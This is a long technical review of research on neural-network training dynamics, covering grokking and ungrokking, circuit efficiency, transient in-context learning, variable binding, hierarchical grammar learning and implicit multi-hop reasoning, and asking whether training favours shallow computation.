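If further training makes a network lose a general algorithm it already runs, the reason cannot be that the algorithm is hard to find, so something in the training must favour the replacement. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, tested for such a loss on addition modulo 113. They trained small transformers until the networks could add every pair of numbers, then continued training them on only a small subset of those pairs. Although the general algorithm was right on every remaining example, the networks lost it and memorised the answers when the subset was small enough.

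Networks often forget old skills when training on new examples changes the weights those skills depend on. Here the later examples all came from the earlier training set, and the algorithm was consistent with all of them.

### Confidence for a given size of weights

Varma and colleagues explain both this reversal and ordinary grokking by parameter efficiency. With weight decay of strength λ, training minimises

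L(θ) = L_CE(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖²,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy and ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy even after every training answer is right, but they usually require larger weights, which raise the penalty. The network settles where the two effects balance.

Suppose two circuits of equal strength both answer every training example correctly, but one needs larger weights to produce the same scores. Shifting some strength from that circuit to the other leaves the scores unchanged and lowers the penalty, so training keeps changing the network even though its answers are already correct. Varma and colleagues call the circuit with the smaller weights more *efficient*.

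In their theory, grokking occurs when a network can fit the training data with either a memorising circuit or a general one, and the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The slower learning delays generalisation, and the greater efficiency leads the general circuit to replace the memorising one.

Varma and colleagues checked that these ingredients are sufficient with a simulation in which both circuits are fixed tables and only their strengths change:

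score(x, y) = w_G·G(x, y) + w_M·M(x, y)

The general table G gives 1 to the right answer for every input and 0 to all others. The memorising table M does the same on the training examples, but on test inputs it gives 1 to a wrong answer. Each circuit's strength is the product of two factors, and the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other. In both circuits, one factor starts at zero. The other starts at 1 in the memorising circuit and 0.005 in the general one. This small factor slows the growth of the factor that started at zero and also multiplies it, so the general circuit's strength at first grows 40,000 times more slowly. At equal strength, the memorising circuit has twice the weight norm of the general one.

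The memorising circuit grew first. The general circuit became noticeable only after about 2,500 steps and then largely replaced the memorising one, so the test loss fell long after the training loss. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the two losses fell together. When the general circuit was slow and also had twice the norm of the memorising one, it never grew, and the test loss stayed high.

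The less efficient circuit can survive alongside the more efficient one. In a network of κ layers with ReLU units and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit with norm P at strength 1 therefore has norm w^(1/κ)·P at strength w. Varma and colleagues prove that, for κ below 2, the loss is lowest when each circuit's strength is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation uses κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so the general circuit, with half the norm of the memorising one, should end up eight times as strong. For κ of 2 or more, the loss is lowest when only the most efficient circuit remains. The simulation assumes the difference in efficiency, so only experiments on trained networks can show whether it exists.

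### The critical dataset size

The general circuit already gives the right answer for a new training example, so it does not have to change when the dataset grows. A memorising circuit has to store almost every new answer, which takes more weight. Memorising should therefore take less weight than the general circuit for very small datasets and more for large ones.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the general circuit needs a squared norm of 600 to reach a certain confidence, and that memorising needs 0.6 per example to reach the same confidence. The two costs are equal when

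0.6 · D = 600, or D = 1,000.

With 3,000 examples, memorising takes 1,800 units, three times the 600 that the general circuit takes. With 400 examples, memorising takes only 240 units, which is less than the general circuit. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two are equally efficient the *critical dataset size*. The argument still holds if the amount memorising takes in a real network doesn't grow linearly with the number of examples, as long as it grows.

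Weight decay multiplies both costs by the same factor, λ/2, so it does not change which cost is lower. The theory therefore predicts that stronger weight decay can speed up the switch but does not move the threshold. This prediction is risky because one might expect a stronger penalty on weights to preserve the general algorithm on smaller datasets.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To measure the two solutions separately, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise. They trained others on large parts of the addition table and kept those in which over 95 per cent of the output came from the wave method that Nanda and colleagues had identified. For a given score, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the general networks needed weights of the same size for every dataset. Random starting weights made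 a large difference, perhaps because some choices of wave frequencies are more efficient than others.

*Ungrokking* is the loss of a general algorithm that a network has already learned. Networks that had learned the full table of 12,769 pairs continued training on subsets of various sizes. Test accuracy stayed high on subsets above a threshold size but fell almost to zero on smaller ones, although the networks still answered every training example correctly. At each subset size, test accuracy was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as predicted. Ungrokking also occurred on many of nine other tasks, and in most of these the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

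Near the threshold, a network might keep both circuits at similar strength and reach only partial test accuracy, which is called *semi-grokking*. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 networks trained from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, and one network levelled off at 83 per cent. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, accuracy stayed near 55 per cent for ten million epochs and then rose to 100 per cent as the weight norm suddenly dropped. They suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient general circuit.

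The threshold also depended on whether the network started with the general algorithm. Networks that did kept about 70 per cent accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, but one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept. One would expect this gap if search difficulty and efficiency both matter, since a network may be able to keep an efficient circuit on a dataset too small for it to find that circuit in reasonable time.

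These results are good evidence for a lasting preference, but the preference is for parameter efficiency, and which circuit it favours depends on the data. Serial depth cannot explain why the preference reverses, because the wave method takes the same computation whether the training set has 400 pairs or 12,000, and both circuits fit in a one-layer transformer. Description length, meaning the length of the shortest program, also explains the reversal poorly. The smallest subsets had 390 pairs, whose answers take about 2,700 bits to store. A program that adds modulo 113 is much shorter, so a bias towards short programs should have kept the general algorithm. Total work is harder to rule out, because a circuit that stores fewer answers might also use fewer active units.

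The theory depends on weight decay, but networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker effect in the same direction, which adds to that of weight decay. They also note that weight norm is only one of the constraints on a network, and that circuits may compete for space in its activations.

### An ability that appears and then fades

In grokking, a general algorithm replaces stored answers. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the opposite order in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. *In-context learning* is the ability to pick up a rule from examples in the input without changing the weights. The researchers gave a 12-layer transformer eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the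 network could find a matching image and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 classes also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights.

Two tests distinguished the strategies. In one, the experimenters gave two classes the labels 0 and 1 at random, so stored labels were useless. In the other, no image in the context matched the ninth image, so copying was useless. In-context learning emerged early, peaked, and then gradually disappeared over as many as 50 million training steps, while stored knowledge slowly increased. An earlier study with the same set-up missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

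The training loss fell throughout, which probably explains the switch. A network that compares images finds a match by *attention*, which also puts some weight on the wrong images. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggest that this imprecision keeps the loss slightly higher than stored labels would, even when every answer is right. If so, the network loses the more general strategy because that strategy fits the training data slightly less well.

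Changing the number of layers did not prevent the decline of in-context learning. More classes and wider networks slowed it. A moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes delayed it, but a very uneven mix stopped in-context learning from appearing at all. The most effective remedy was a penalty on squared weights. At suitable strengths, it preserved in-context learning for as long as the experiments ran, and the stored labels faded instead. Singh, Chan and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs a smaller weight norm, and Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains both sets of results. A small advantage in training loss decides which strategy survives without the penalty, but a smaller norm can outweigh that advantage when the penalty is applied.

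### When the two strategies share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Using 12,800 classes and two labelled images before the query, they found that a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network had stored which label belonged to each class, but it could use this knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong image. Its second layer found that label and copied it. The network was right 98.7 per cent of the time when choosing only between the two labels in the context, but its accuracy over all labels was below 0.1 per cent when the right label was missing.

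The two strategies used nearly the same second layer. During the switch, the first layer's heads stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to their own. Replacing the second layer of networks from earlier in training with the one from the end hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very beginning of training.

This sharing also explains why in-context learning appeared first. When the labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work, networks got stuck on a long plateau, but they learned quickly if they were given the second layer of a finished network. On the original data, the slowly forming hybrid builds that layer, and in-context learning can use it before the hybrid is complete. The hybrid did not need in-context learning. It developed at nearly the usual pace when the experimenters blocked the first layer from attending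 to the previous position.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues then made in-context learning persist by making the matching image in the context identical to the query, which made matching easier. In the original data, the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character. The same change worked in a 12-layer network. The idea for the experiment came from a simple mathematical model in which two mechanisms share two of their three parts. In the model, the slower mechanism eventually replaces the faster one only if it can reach a lower loss.

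The evidence against a strong preference for shallow computation is fairly good, although a weak one could have been outweighed by a difference in loss or needed longer to show. A one-layer transformer can learn the hybrid strategy but not in-context learning, which needs a second layer here, so a lasting preference for shallow computation would favour the hybrid. With identical images, the network kept the deeper strategy, although the hybrid was still available and still needed only one layer. The original switch could look like evidence for the preference, but those networks still used both layers afterwards. Their second layer depended on the first for finding labels and for copying them, and removing either contribution cut accuracy from 98.7 per cent to below 60.

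### Data diversity and training time

A more recent paper, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), tries to predict which strategy a network will use at each stage of training, using three kinds of task. In the simplest, a transformer sees a series of coloured balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next colour. The transformer can memorise the urns and work out which one is in use, or it can count the colours so far, which also works for urns it has never seen.

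Their formula gives the odds that the network memorises after N training steps:

log-odds = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)

ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with memorising, and ΔK is how much more complex memorising is. The numbers γ and α come from fitting the formula to trained networks, as does an adjustment within ΔK. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time of the switch,

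N* = (ΔK / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity at the same difference in loss would quadruple the time. More urns also reduce the advantage of memorising, so the time grows faster than the number of urns and may become unlimited. With the three fitted numbers, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions on linear regression. Networks with wider feed-forward parts memorised more, and the fitted formula gave them a smaller complexity penalty.

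Wurgaft and colleagues measure complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy, which estimates description length and leaves out running time. But an ordinary program that compares the balls with every stored urn also takes longer to run as D grows. Because running time and description length increase together, the good fit does not show which of the two matters.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, intervened in the training instead. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K *Markov chains*, in which the current symbol sets the probabilities of the next one. The general strategy predicts the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in induction. The memorising strategy identifies the chain and recalls its probabilities, so it predicts better from short sequences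 if the chain appeared in training.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised without first learning the general strategy. Near 94, some networks learned the general strategy quickly, while others with different starting weights never learned it during the run. The outcome depended on how quickly the network learned each circuit. The threshold number of chains doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit without altering what it could compute, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by identifying each chain to the network.

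With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the networks generalised first and memorised later. The time between the two grew as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so halving the distance to 7,000 made it about four times as long. Above 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect the general strategy to last, probably because the network lacks the capacity to store and retrieve so many chains. They could not train the networks long enough to prove this, and estimated the threshold from the trend.

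These networks switched from the general strategy to the memorising one, even though the general strategy needs less serial computation. It can work with the two attention blocks alone, while the memorising strategy passes its results through both attention blocks and both feed-forward blocks. The switch lowered the training loss, so any bias toward less computation was too weak to prevent it.

### One solution or two

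All these accounts treat generalising and memorising as separate strategies. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that in linear regression the general solution can be a partly learned version of the memorising one. They analyse models with fixed features, which learn simple parts of a function before complicated ones. The memorising solution consists of many terms. Its simplest terms depend only on the average and spread of the training tasks, and together they nearly equal the general solution. Later terms depend on finer details of the individual training tasks and shift the predictions towards those tasks. The model therefore generalises first and memorises later without switching circuits.

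This account instead predicts that the number of training tasks matters less than how closely their statistics match those of the full range of tasks. With only four carefully chosen tasks, a fixed-feature network generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion examples. Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks and altered the tasks' finer statistics while keeping their number fixed. Removing the first detail that a network should exploit, according to the theory, prevented memorisation for the whole run, and reducing that detail delayed it. In randomly drawn tasks, such details shrink as the number of tasks grows, which would explain why diversity usually helps. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that test loss rises during training with 10 tasks but falls steadily with 100.

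If Turnbull and Simon are right about linear regression, generalisation fades there without two finished solutions competing. The fading is also not evidence about how much computation each solution needs, because a model with fixed features computes the same features at every stage and only changes how it combines them. Their account fits the other tasks less easily, because Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues could change one strategy by altering a single layer, and Gibson and colleagues could help one circuit by slowing its competitor.

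### The missing experiment on running cost

The experiments so far varied the data, the weight penalty and the speed of learning, but none varied the computation needed to run a solution while holding the rest fixed. In modular addition, the later solution needed the same depth as the one it replaced. In the image task it could have used less, and in the Markov chains it needed more. Training loss and weight norm explain these outcomes better than depth, but a small preference for less computation could have gone unnoticed.

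To test whether a circuit's depth affects its survival, an experimenter could build two circuits by hand into the same network. Both would give the right answer on every training example, with equal confidence and equal weight norm, but one would need two consecutive layers and the other eight. The circuits would disagree on some test inputs, so the network's answers there would show which circuit determined its output.

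If training changed only the strength of each circuit, as in Varma and colleagues' simulation, two circuits with identical outputs would receive identical gradients, whatever their depth. So the weights inside the circuits have to be free to change. This creates a problem, because depth then affects how quickly training can strengthen a circuit. In a simple ReLU network without biases, doubling a circuit's output means increasing every weight by 41 per cent if the circuit has two layers, but by only 9 per cent if it has eight.

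The experimenter would therefore need to train many pairs of circuits, with and without weight decay, varying depth, efficiency and speed of strengthening independently. If the shallower circuit survived more often among pairs matched on efficiency and speed, training would tend to keep circuits with lower serial depth. The same design could test the effect of total work by varying the number of active units instead of the number of layers.

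## Multi-step reasoning that transformers learn after simpler rules

Some tasks allow a rough version of this comparison without hand-built circuits. In these tasks, a rule that needs only a layer or two appears early in training and produces many correct answers, and an algorithm that needs several successive layers appears later. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, created such a task from short computer programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the 17th line names the variable whose value the model must give.

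A shortened program might read d = 3, b = 8, q = b, e = d, z = q, with z as the variable to evaluate. Since z equals q, q equals b and b equals 8, finding the answer takes three steps, or *hops*. The lines about d and e are distractors. The actual programs required one to four hops. The program generator tended to produce long chains, so most programs contained several, and a network could not succeed by picking the longest.

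Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs and tested it on others. For the first 800 steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, with an accuracy of about 12 per cent, barely better than guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent and stayed near that level until about step 14,000. It then rose to 99 per cent, and was above 99.9 per cent when training ended at step 105,400. Six runs with different random seeds all went through the same three phases.

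During the middle phase, the network mostly answered with the digit on the first line or, if the second line contained a digit, with the digit there. In the shortened program, the first-line rule gives 3, which is wrong for z but would be right for e. The rule often works because long chains tend to start near the top, and because the first line has no earlier variable to refer to and so always contains a digit. At this stage, the network was right on over 90 per cent of the programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65 per cent of those with the answer on line 2.

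### Tracing a value through the layers

To find out how the finished network reaches an answer, Wu and colleagues used *patching*. They ran the network on two programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain, such as b = 8 and b = 5. During the first run, they replaced the activations at one layer and one position in the text with those from the second run. If the output changes from 8 to 5, the activations at that point carry the value. Repeating this for every layer and position shows the value's path through the network.

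In the example, attention heads in layers 6 and 7 copy the 8 from its own line to the b in "q = b". Heads in layers 7 to 9 pass it to the q in "z = q" and then to the z in the query. Heads in layer 11 move it to the final position, where the network produces its answer. One head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third hops. The route for one-hop programs was well developed by step 60,000, while the routes for longer chains developed later and gave weaker signals.

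This method does more work than a single query requires. Information flows only from earlier text to later text, so the activations on the assignment lines are the same whichever variable the last line names. The 8 reaches the line about z regardless of the query, and the network presumably resolves the distractor chains in the same way. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the relevant variables, because linear probes could not recover the full list of values from any one position. But each line could hold its own value without any position holding them all. The network could have avoided the extra work by starting from the query and following one chain backwards, so the method it learned is some evidence against a strong preference for methods that do little total work.

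Parts of such an algorithm can also develop separately. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a task that combines variable assignment with modular addition and finds that a transformer learns the arithmetic first, independently of the assignments.

### Why the first-line rule survives

The finished network still uses the first-line rule. When the answer is on line 1 and two or more hops away, the digit moves to the final position after the first layer without passing along the chain. Patching the final position at this stage changed the output in over 80 per cent of programs with first-line answers, and still did so at the end of training. The general mechanism developed on top of the rule and overrides it when the rule would give the wrong answer.

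A lasting bias toward less computation would produce this pattern, because the network would use the short route wherever it gives the right answer. But the pattern could also arise without that bias, because almost no gradient remains to remove the rule once the network answers these programs correctly. Weight decay was also too weak to remove it. Wu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0001 and a step size that peaked at 0.0001, so in standard software an unused weight would take about 69 million steps to halve.

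The second-line rule helps separate these explanations because it uses the same short route as the first-line rule but faded as the general mechanism developed. A preference based on depth alone should have preserved both rules. The difference may be due to their reliability. The first line always contains a digit, while the second does so only about 30 per cent of the time, and the second-line rule was less accurate from the start. Replacing it may therefore have reduced the loss more than replacing the first-line rule.

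The first-line rule also causes errors on unfamiliar programs. Wu and colleagues tested the network on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy remained high at most lengths. When it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. So the general mechanism does not take over when the first-line rule fails in these programs. The network may never have learned to use the general mechanism for first-line answers, because the first-line rule, learned earlier, had already removed the errors that would have trained it to.

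*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) offers some theoretical support for this kind of interference. It analyses a one-layer transformer and finds that memorisation in the feed-forward part suppresses the gradient that would train the attention part to attend to the relevant tokens. It identifies this suppression as the main cause of the delay in grokking.

A cleaner test would first train a network on programs whose answer is never on line 1, so that only the general mechanism is useful, and then add the ordinary programs. If the network immediately answered the ordinary programs correctly and the short route still grew, a preference for shallow computation would be the more likely explanation.

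### Grammar rules that fit the same training data

The first-line rule fails on many training programs, so a better rule lowers the loss. But in some grammar experiments, the early rule is right on every training example. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My dog does chase the cats that do sleep" becomes "Does my dog chase the cats that do sleep?" A *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while a *hierarchical rule* moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules fit all the training questions, but they disagree about "My dog who doesn't bark does sleep", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

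The networks gave perfect answers on familiar types of sentence early in training. Much later, many began to apply the hierarchical rule to unfamiliar types, a change that Murty and colleagues call *structural grokking*. Earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off, and reported accuracy below 20 per cent on unfamiliar ones. With longer training, average accuracy on them across random seeds reached about 80 per cent.

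Murty and colleagues trained networks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten seeds each, and found that those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. The shallow networks may have had too few layers for the rule. But the deepest networks had more than enough and also did worse, so the number of layers the rule requires can't fully explain the results. Weight norms rose during training at every depth, so a simple bias toward small weights probably didn't cause the switch to the hierarchical rule.

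To see what happened to the linear rule, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, switched off attention heads, without changing any weights, and searched for one subset of heads that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. In one run, the linear subset appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical subset at about step 9,000. At that later step, the whole network was right on only 5 per cent of the unfamiliar sentences. Both subsets could still be present at the end of training, even though the network's answers had moved towards the hierarchical rule.

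Ahuja and colleagues then expanded the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule. The network generalised within a few thousand steps, and they found no linear subset with any of the 128 search settings they tried. The linear rule would still have been right on about five out of six training questions. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they found no hierarchical subset.

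These experiments suggest that a rule can survive as long as the training data never contradict it, even without any preference for running it. However, the whole network may not rely on the linear subset. The rule also seems never to have formed with the contradictory data, so the experiment does not show that training can remove an established rule. In variable binding, by contrast, a first-line rule did form even though it failed on many programs, probably because the general mechanism took much longer to find.

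### What the data and the training objective reward

If both grammar rules answer every training question correctly, something else must favour the hierarchical one. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) traced much of this preference to a secondary task. The usual training set also contains statements that the network only has to copy, and some of them have a clause in the middle, as in "My dog who doesn't bark does sleep". Qin and colleagues changed only these statements and trained networks with 50 random seeds for each version. No network learned the hierarchical rule when none of the statements had a clause in the middle, but the networks strongly favoured it when all of them did.

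The copied statements don't indicate which verb to move. But the network also learns to predict each word of a statement from the words before it, and a clause in the middle separates the subject from its verb. Tracking the structure therefore lowers the loss on these sentences, and the network can use the same computation to form questions. Ahuja and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Of the five training objectives they tested, only the one that predicts every word, including those in the input, consistently led to the hierarchical rule.

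When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and scored 100 per cent on unfamiliar sentences, some settled on the linear rule and scored zero, and the rest kept switching between the two. Accuracy on familiar sentences was stable in every run. The outcome also depended on how many sentence structures appeared among the copied statements. With fewer than five, networks memorised those structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably adopted a general rule.

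Qin and colleagues conclude that structural grokking comes from competition between parts of the data that favour different rules. Without that competition, their networks learned one rule or the other with no gradual transition. Running the hierarchical rule should take about as much computation in either case, so the amount of computation does not explain why networks learn it late on some data and early on other data.

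Description length may also affect which rule a transformer learns. Ahuja and colleagues compared two kinds of grammar that could have generated the training sentences, scoring each on simplicity and fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar scored higher, but not in a case where the linear grammar did. A rule that seems more complicated for one verb can be part of a simpler description of whole sentences.

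However, transformers do not always learn the harder rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), transformers learned to classify sequences that fit either a counting rule or a nesting rule. Networks that came to follow the nesting rule often did so long after their accuracy on sequences like those in training had levelled off, and only three followed it completely.

### Combining two facts in one pass

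In two-hop reasoning, transformers first memorise answers. Suppose a network has learned that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben's home town is Oslo. To work out the home town of Ana's teacher without writing out the intermediate step, it has to find Ben first and then use Ben to find Oslo. If it has memorised the answer, it needs only one lookup.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts of this kind and many two-hop answers that follow from them. By about step 14,000 of one run, the network had fitted the training set but answered at most 9.2 per cent of new combinations correctly. After around 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly.

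Patching showed that the lower layers of the finished network look up Ben, and the fifth layer holds the result at the position of the word "teacher". The upper layers then use it to look up Oslo. Wang and colleagues could already read the intermediate person from the network when it had only memorised its training set. The second lookup developed later, during the long delay. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) likewise recovered the intermediate entity 92 per cent of the time during memorisation, but transplanting it into another question had almost no useful effect until the network began to generalise.

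Wang and colleagues explain the eventual switch by circuit efficiency, which is training's tendency to favour circuits that need smaller weights. The run above had 7.2 two-hop answers for each basic fact available for combination, or 273,600 in all. The memorising circuit has to store these and the 40,000 basic facts, a total of 313,600 items. The general circuit has to store each basic fact at most twice, once for each lookup, so it needs at most 80,000 items. With 18 answers per fact, the memorising circuit has to store about 724,000 items, while the maximum for the general circuit is still 80,000.

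As the theory predicts, a higher ratio of inferred to basic facts brought generalisation forward. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training set. The delay had almost disappeared, even though the solution still needed two lookups in a row. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change the delay as measured in passes through the data, but stronger weight decay shortened it.

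The effect of weight decay supports the efficiency account. The effect of the ratio is more ambiguous, because more combinations per fact also provide more evidence that the facts combine, which could make the general circuit easier for gradient descent to find. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes the process differently, at least for networks that share weights between layers. In its account, these networks follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking, and the long final phase gradually brings rarely practised facts into an existing circuit.

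### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Wang and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the basic facts out of all two-hop training examples. Their network learned these facts individually, but its general circuit never combined them, even after two million steps. The network had stored them only in the lower layers, because nothing in training required them in the upper layers, where the second lookup takes place.

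The same researchers also trained a network to compare two people's ages. The network looks up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compares them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. It could compare ages using facts that it had never used in a comparison during training. But this ability also appeared only long after the network had fitted its training set, so the need for two lookups in a row can't explain such delays in general.

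Ye and colleagues traced the difficulty with composition to the second lookup, since their networks eventually used unpractised facts only in the first. Forcing the lower and upper layers to share weights removes the problem by making every fact available to both lookups. Wang and colleagues showed that a network with shared weights does learn to combine unpractised facts, though much more slowly than practised ones.

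In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) extended this by running the same four layers several times in a row. With one pass, the network never learned to combine unpractised facts. With two passes it learned to do so in about 7,000 epochs, and with four passes in about 2,000. The four-pass network also took fewer hours to learn, although each training step involved more computation. An ordinary 8-layer network, which is as deep as the two-pass version but doesn't reuse layers, failed completely, so depth alone was not enough.

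Ordinary transformers can succeed if the training data place the facts at the position where the second lookup happens. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, presented every basic fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved it to that position. The network then combined the unpractised facts perfectly, with no extra two-hop examples. It failed when only the unpractised facts appeared in the new format, apparently because the practised facts were needed to link that format to the two-hop circuit. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) also changes the training data, using augmentation to try to produce grokking on real-world questions that require several facts.

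Networks can also learn a shallow solution in a related task. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks only on single facts and on examples in which the network repeats the name of the intermediate entity. The networks could then answer two-hop questions without having trained on any. Even a one-layer model did this, by linking the first entity directly to the final answer. As the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine, the accuracy of the one-layer model and of a standard GPT-2 model declined together, which suggests that the deeper model used a similar shortcut.

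Lin and colleagues base their explanation on weight size. In the one-layer model, gradient descent favours the solution that fits the training examples with the smallest weights, and they prove that this solution also creates the direct link. The proof does not involve depth. No training example required two lookups, so the loss did not directly favour learning a longer method. Venuto and Venuto tried the same training examples on their harder task and found no generalisation.

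### Longer chains and the amount of data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of training data needed grew much faster than the number of hops. On the larger of their two datasets, about 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, but three hops needed ten times as many and four hops a hundred times as many. If the computation itself caused the delay, one might expect the difficulty to grow roughly in proportion to the number of hops. The trained four-hop network looked up the intermediate people one after another, from the lower layers to the higher ones.

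Yao and colleagues attribute this growth to the number of possible combinations. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to choose two and 160,000 ways to choose four. When they fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, the network learned from the original 20,000 questions. This supports the search explanation but doesn't isolate it, because fixing the relations may also have reduced the necessary depth. A network can replace the first two lookups with one if their relations never change.

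They also prove that the number of layers L must grow with the number of hops k in the worst case, if attention does not depend on the person in the question:

L ≥ k / (8·p·d·H)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width and H is the number of attention heads. With 16 bits, a width of 768 and 12 heads, one layer satisfies the bound for more than a million hops. So the theorem supports a general link between hops and depth, but it does not explain why a real network uses several layers for four hops.

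### How strong a preference for shallow computation could be

The variable-binding network learned a longer computation when its early rules were wrong on 44 per cent of the test programs. The difference in loss was so large that the network might have switched even with a fairly strong bias toward shallow computation. The experiment therefore rules out only a bias strong enough to prevent the switch despite that error rate.

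Two-hop reasoning puts a tighter limit on how strong a preference for low serial depth could be. Wang and colleagues' network had already memorised every training answer, so moving to the general circuit could lower the training loss only slightly. Training still produced the general circuit, even though it needs two lookups in a row instead of one. Any such preference must have been weaker than the combined effect of weight decay and the small remaining difference in loss. This is fairly strong evidence against a speed prior in which depth matters more than the size of the weights.

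Kohli and colleagues' results suggest the same. They set the starting weights so that each pass through the layers initially left its input unchanged, so the networks began by doing no useful computation. Training moved the networks away from this state, and they learned the general solution sooner when allowed more passes. However, the experimenters fixed the number of passes, so the networks could not have saved running time by doing less.

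A weak preference could still decide between solutions that are otherwise equally good. Such a preference could explain the surviving first-line rule and the direct link in Lin and colleagues' networks, but the vanishing gradient could also explain the first, and the size of the weights could explain the second. None of these studies compared solutions matched on loss and weight norm.

It is also unclear how much depth the late solutions need. Wu and colleagues' network trained on chains of no more than four hops, but it was accurate on chains of up to 13 when the answer was not near the top of the program. The network has only 12 layers, so it cannot follow a 13-hop chain at one hop per layer. It must sometimes cover several hops at once or find the answer another way. Guessing may have helped, because a 13-hop chain in a 16-line program leaves only three other lines that could contain a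 competing digit.

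## State tracking, where transformers learn parallel shortcuts

State-tracking tasks make it easier to study how a transformer can process several steps at once, because theorems give the number of layers this requires.

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed, finite set of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed rule δ turns the current state and the new symbol into the next state:

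q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after step t and σ_t is the symbol read at that step. A light switch that reads "press" or "wait" has two states, and its final state depends on whether the number of presses is odd.

Applying the rule literally gives a sequential algorithm. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a parallel shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They focus mainly on shortcuts of moderate width, since an enormously wide network could store the answer to every possible input.

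### Tracking 100 shuffles in seven layers

Suppose a model reads 100 shuffles of five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each one. A 12-layer transformer that applies one shuffle per layer gets through about 12. But two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle, and grouping them differently doesn't change the result, so ((ab)c)d is the same as (ab)(cd). After one layer, each position can therefore hold the combined effect of the last two shuffles. That number doubles with each layer and reaches 128 after seven, which is enough for all 100.

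The intermediate results in this method describe the effects of stretches of input, not states. A position that has combined shuffles 61 to 64 holds what those four shuffles would do to any starting order, and computing this doesn't require the order after shuffle 60. For automata in general, the network has to record where each stretch of input would lead from every possible state.

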